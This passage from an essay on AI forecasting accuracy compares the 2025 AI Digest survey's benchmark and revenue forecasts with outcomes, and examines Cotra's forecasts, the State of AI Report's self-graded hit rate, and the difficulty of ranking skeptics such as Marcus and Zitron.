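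Prices like these exist for very few of the skeptics' forecasts. For the rest, an auditor has to look for surveys or statements by informed opponents.

### The AI Digest survey

The best record of what other people expected from 2025 is AI Digest's survey, which Epoch AI analyzed with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project after the year ended. AI Digest found most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

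Survey respondents forecast a score on each of five benchmarks, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
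| SWE-bench Verified (small repairs to real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Technology named as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

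The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, but the nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were much too low, and those who answered after it were somewhat too high, so the two errors roughly canceled out. On Cybench, some participants thought companies would hesitate to report high scores because these would look like evidence of dangerous hacking skills.

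Survey participants also forecast whether the risk level of OpenAI's models would rise in four areas that the company tracks. It rose in three, and OpenAI stopped tracking the fourth. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. The weapons forecast was the worst, because participants did not expect models to give much useful help to people without expertise.

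Someone who expected no change would have done very well on Marcus's list, beating him by a point, but very badly on AI Digest's survey for the same year. The survey's median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change on every question except the one about public opinion. Marcus mostly asked about faults and institutions, which change slowly, while AI Digest mostly asked about quantities that people expected to move.

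Participants made their largest error on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Cotra, who came third overall, made much the same mistake. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion, while the resolution she used was $30.5 billion. She started from about $4.5 billion, so she was predicting almost fourfold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer. She was also somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. Her errors were the opposite of what people usually expect from AI enthusiasts, who are supposed to understand the technology's progress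 but overrate its usefulness.

Marcus told his readers to expect tentative adoption and modest profits, and he was right about both at the end of 2025. But forecasters who were far more bullish underestimated customer spending by nearly half, and a reader of his list would probably have underestimated it by at least as much.

The survey gives little evidence that any particular outlook on AI makes people better forecasters. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th out of 413. The project is known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, so very bullish people could do well. In the 2022 tournament,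 short-term accuracy was likewise unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

About a third of participants also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome, compared with between 70% and 87% for the other questions in the table. So these forecasters were fairly well calibrated about benchmarks but badly overconfident about revenue. Marcus and Zitron gave no ranges, so their calibration can't be measured this way.

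Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also come with ranges. Her median for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year. One was solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several AI systems got a perfect score. If AI manages all five, she will have been slightly underconfident, and if it manages only two, badly overconfident.

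### How the State of AI Report grades itself

The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions from its 2018 to 2025 editions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Each prediction is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The next edition gives a verdict with a one-line reason and leaves the original wording unchanged.

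One 2025 prediction, for example, was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made through AI agents, while spending on advertising by such agents reached $5 billion. The State of AI Report marked it a miss because there was no evidence that either threshold had been reached. The numerical thresholds make that verdict harder to dispute than a verdict on whether corporate adoption was "modest".

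Predicting nothing unusual would probably have scored worse than the report did on its own questions, although the report's page on its accuracy says this strategy "would score well and say nothing". Suppose that all 69 predictions were forecasts of change, which is roughly how the page describes them. Someone who rejected every one would have earned a point for each miss and half a point for each partial hit, or 29.5 out of 69 (43%), compared with the report's 57%. By the same method, Marcus scored 85% on his 2025 list and the status-quo forecaster scored 90%, so the report's 57% is probably more impressive than Marcus's 85%.

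The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the report's predictions may have been widely expected, which would make rejecting them all an easy strategy to beat. The report's grades are also its own. The 2025 edition received two full hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its 45% score depends heavily on how generous the graders were with partial hits. The page has a warning to treat partial hits with suspicion, and it includes reasons for the grades, so readers can at least check them.

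The report's misses resemble those of the skeptics. Its accuracy was 75% on what companies in the industry would do but only 38% on investment, though it had graded just four investment predictions at that point. Several misses had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody had by the deadline, though spending later passed that level. The report still counts the prediction as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". If Zitron's supporters accepted that rule, they could no longer defend him as merely early.

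### What cannot be compared

We can't rank all these forecasters by a single percentage. Marcus recommended AI Digest's survey to his readers at the end of his 2025 list, but the list gives no number for any of the survey's questions. His Brier score of 0.161 is lower than the 0.26 for the survey's three risk questions, but we can't tell from this who is the better forecaster, because most of his questions were easier and the probabilities behind his score are guesses.

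Zitron's record is not comparable with Marcus's. Zitron mostly forecasts breaks in a trend, such as a company running out of investors or a market turning against AI, which are harder to predict than hallucinations continuing. Luu's selection of Zitron's predictions also followed different rules than a complete yearly list would. But Zitron did worse on his own questions than a simple rule would have. Someone who had assumed in July 2024 that OpenAI would keep raising huge sums and growing fast would have been right about the next funding round, the one after it and the company's revenue, while Zitron was right only about the first of these.

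Narayanan and Kapoor have made too few checkable forecasts for an accuracy percentage to mean much, and their main thesis covers decades. Newport has made only one checkable forecast.

A fair comparison needs people to answer the same question on the same date and state how confident they are. The bet between Marcus and Brundage comes close. At odds of 10 to 1, it made financial sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus needed only a 9% chance, so his side of the bet is little evidence of how confident he was, and according to a note added to the terms, the odds should not be read as a sign that Marcus had doubts. Early forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance. A 91% forecast will have a squared error of 0.83 if Brundage loses, and the Metaculus forecast will have a squared error of 0.69 if he wins.
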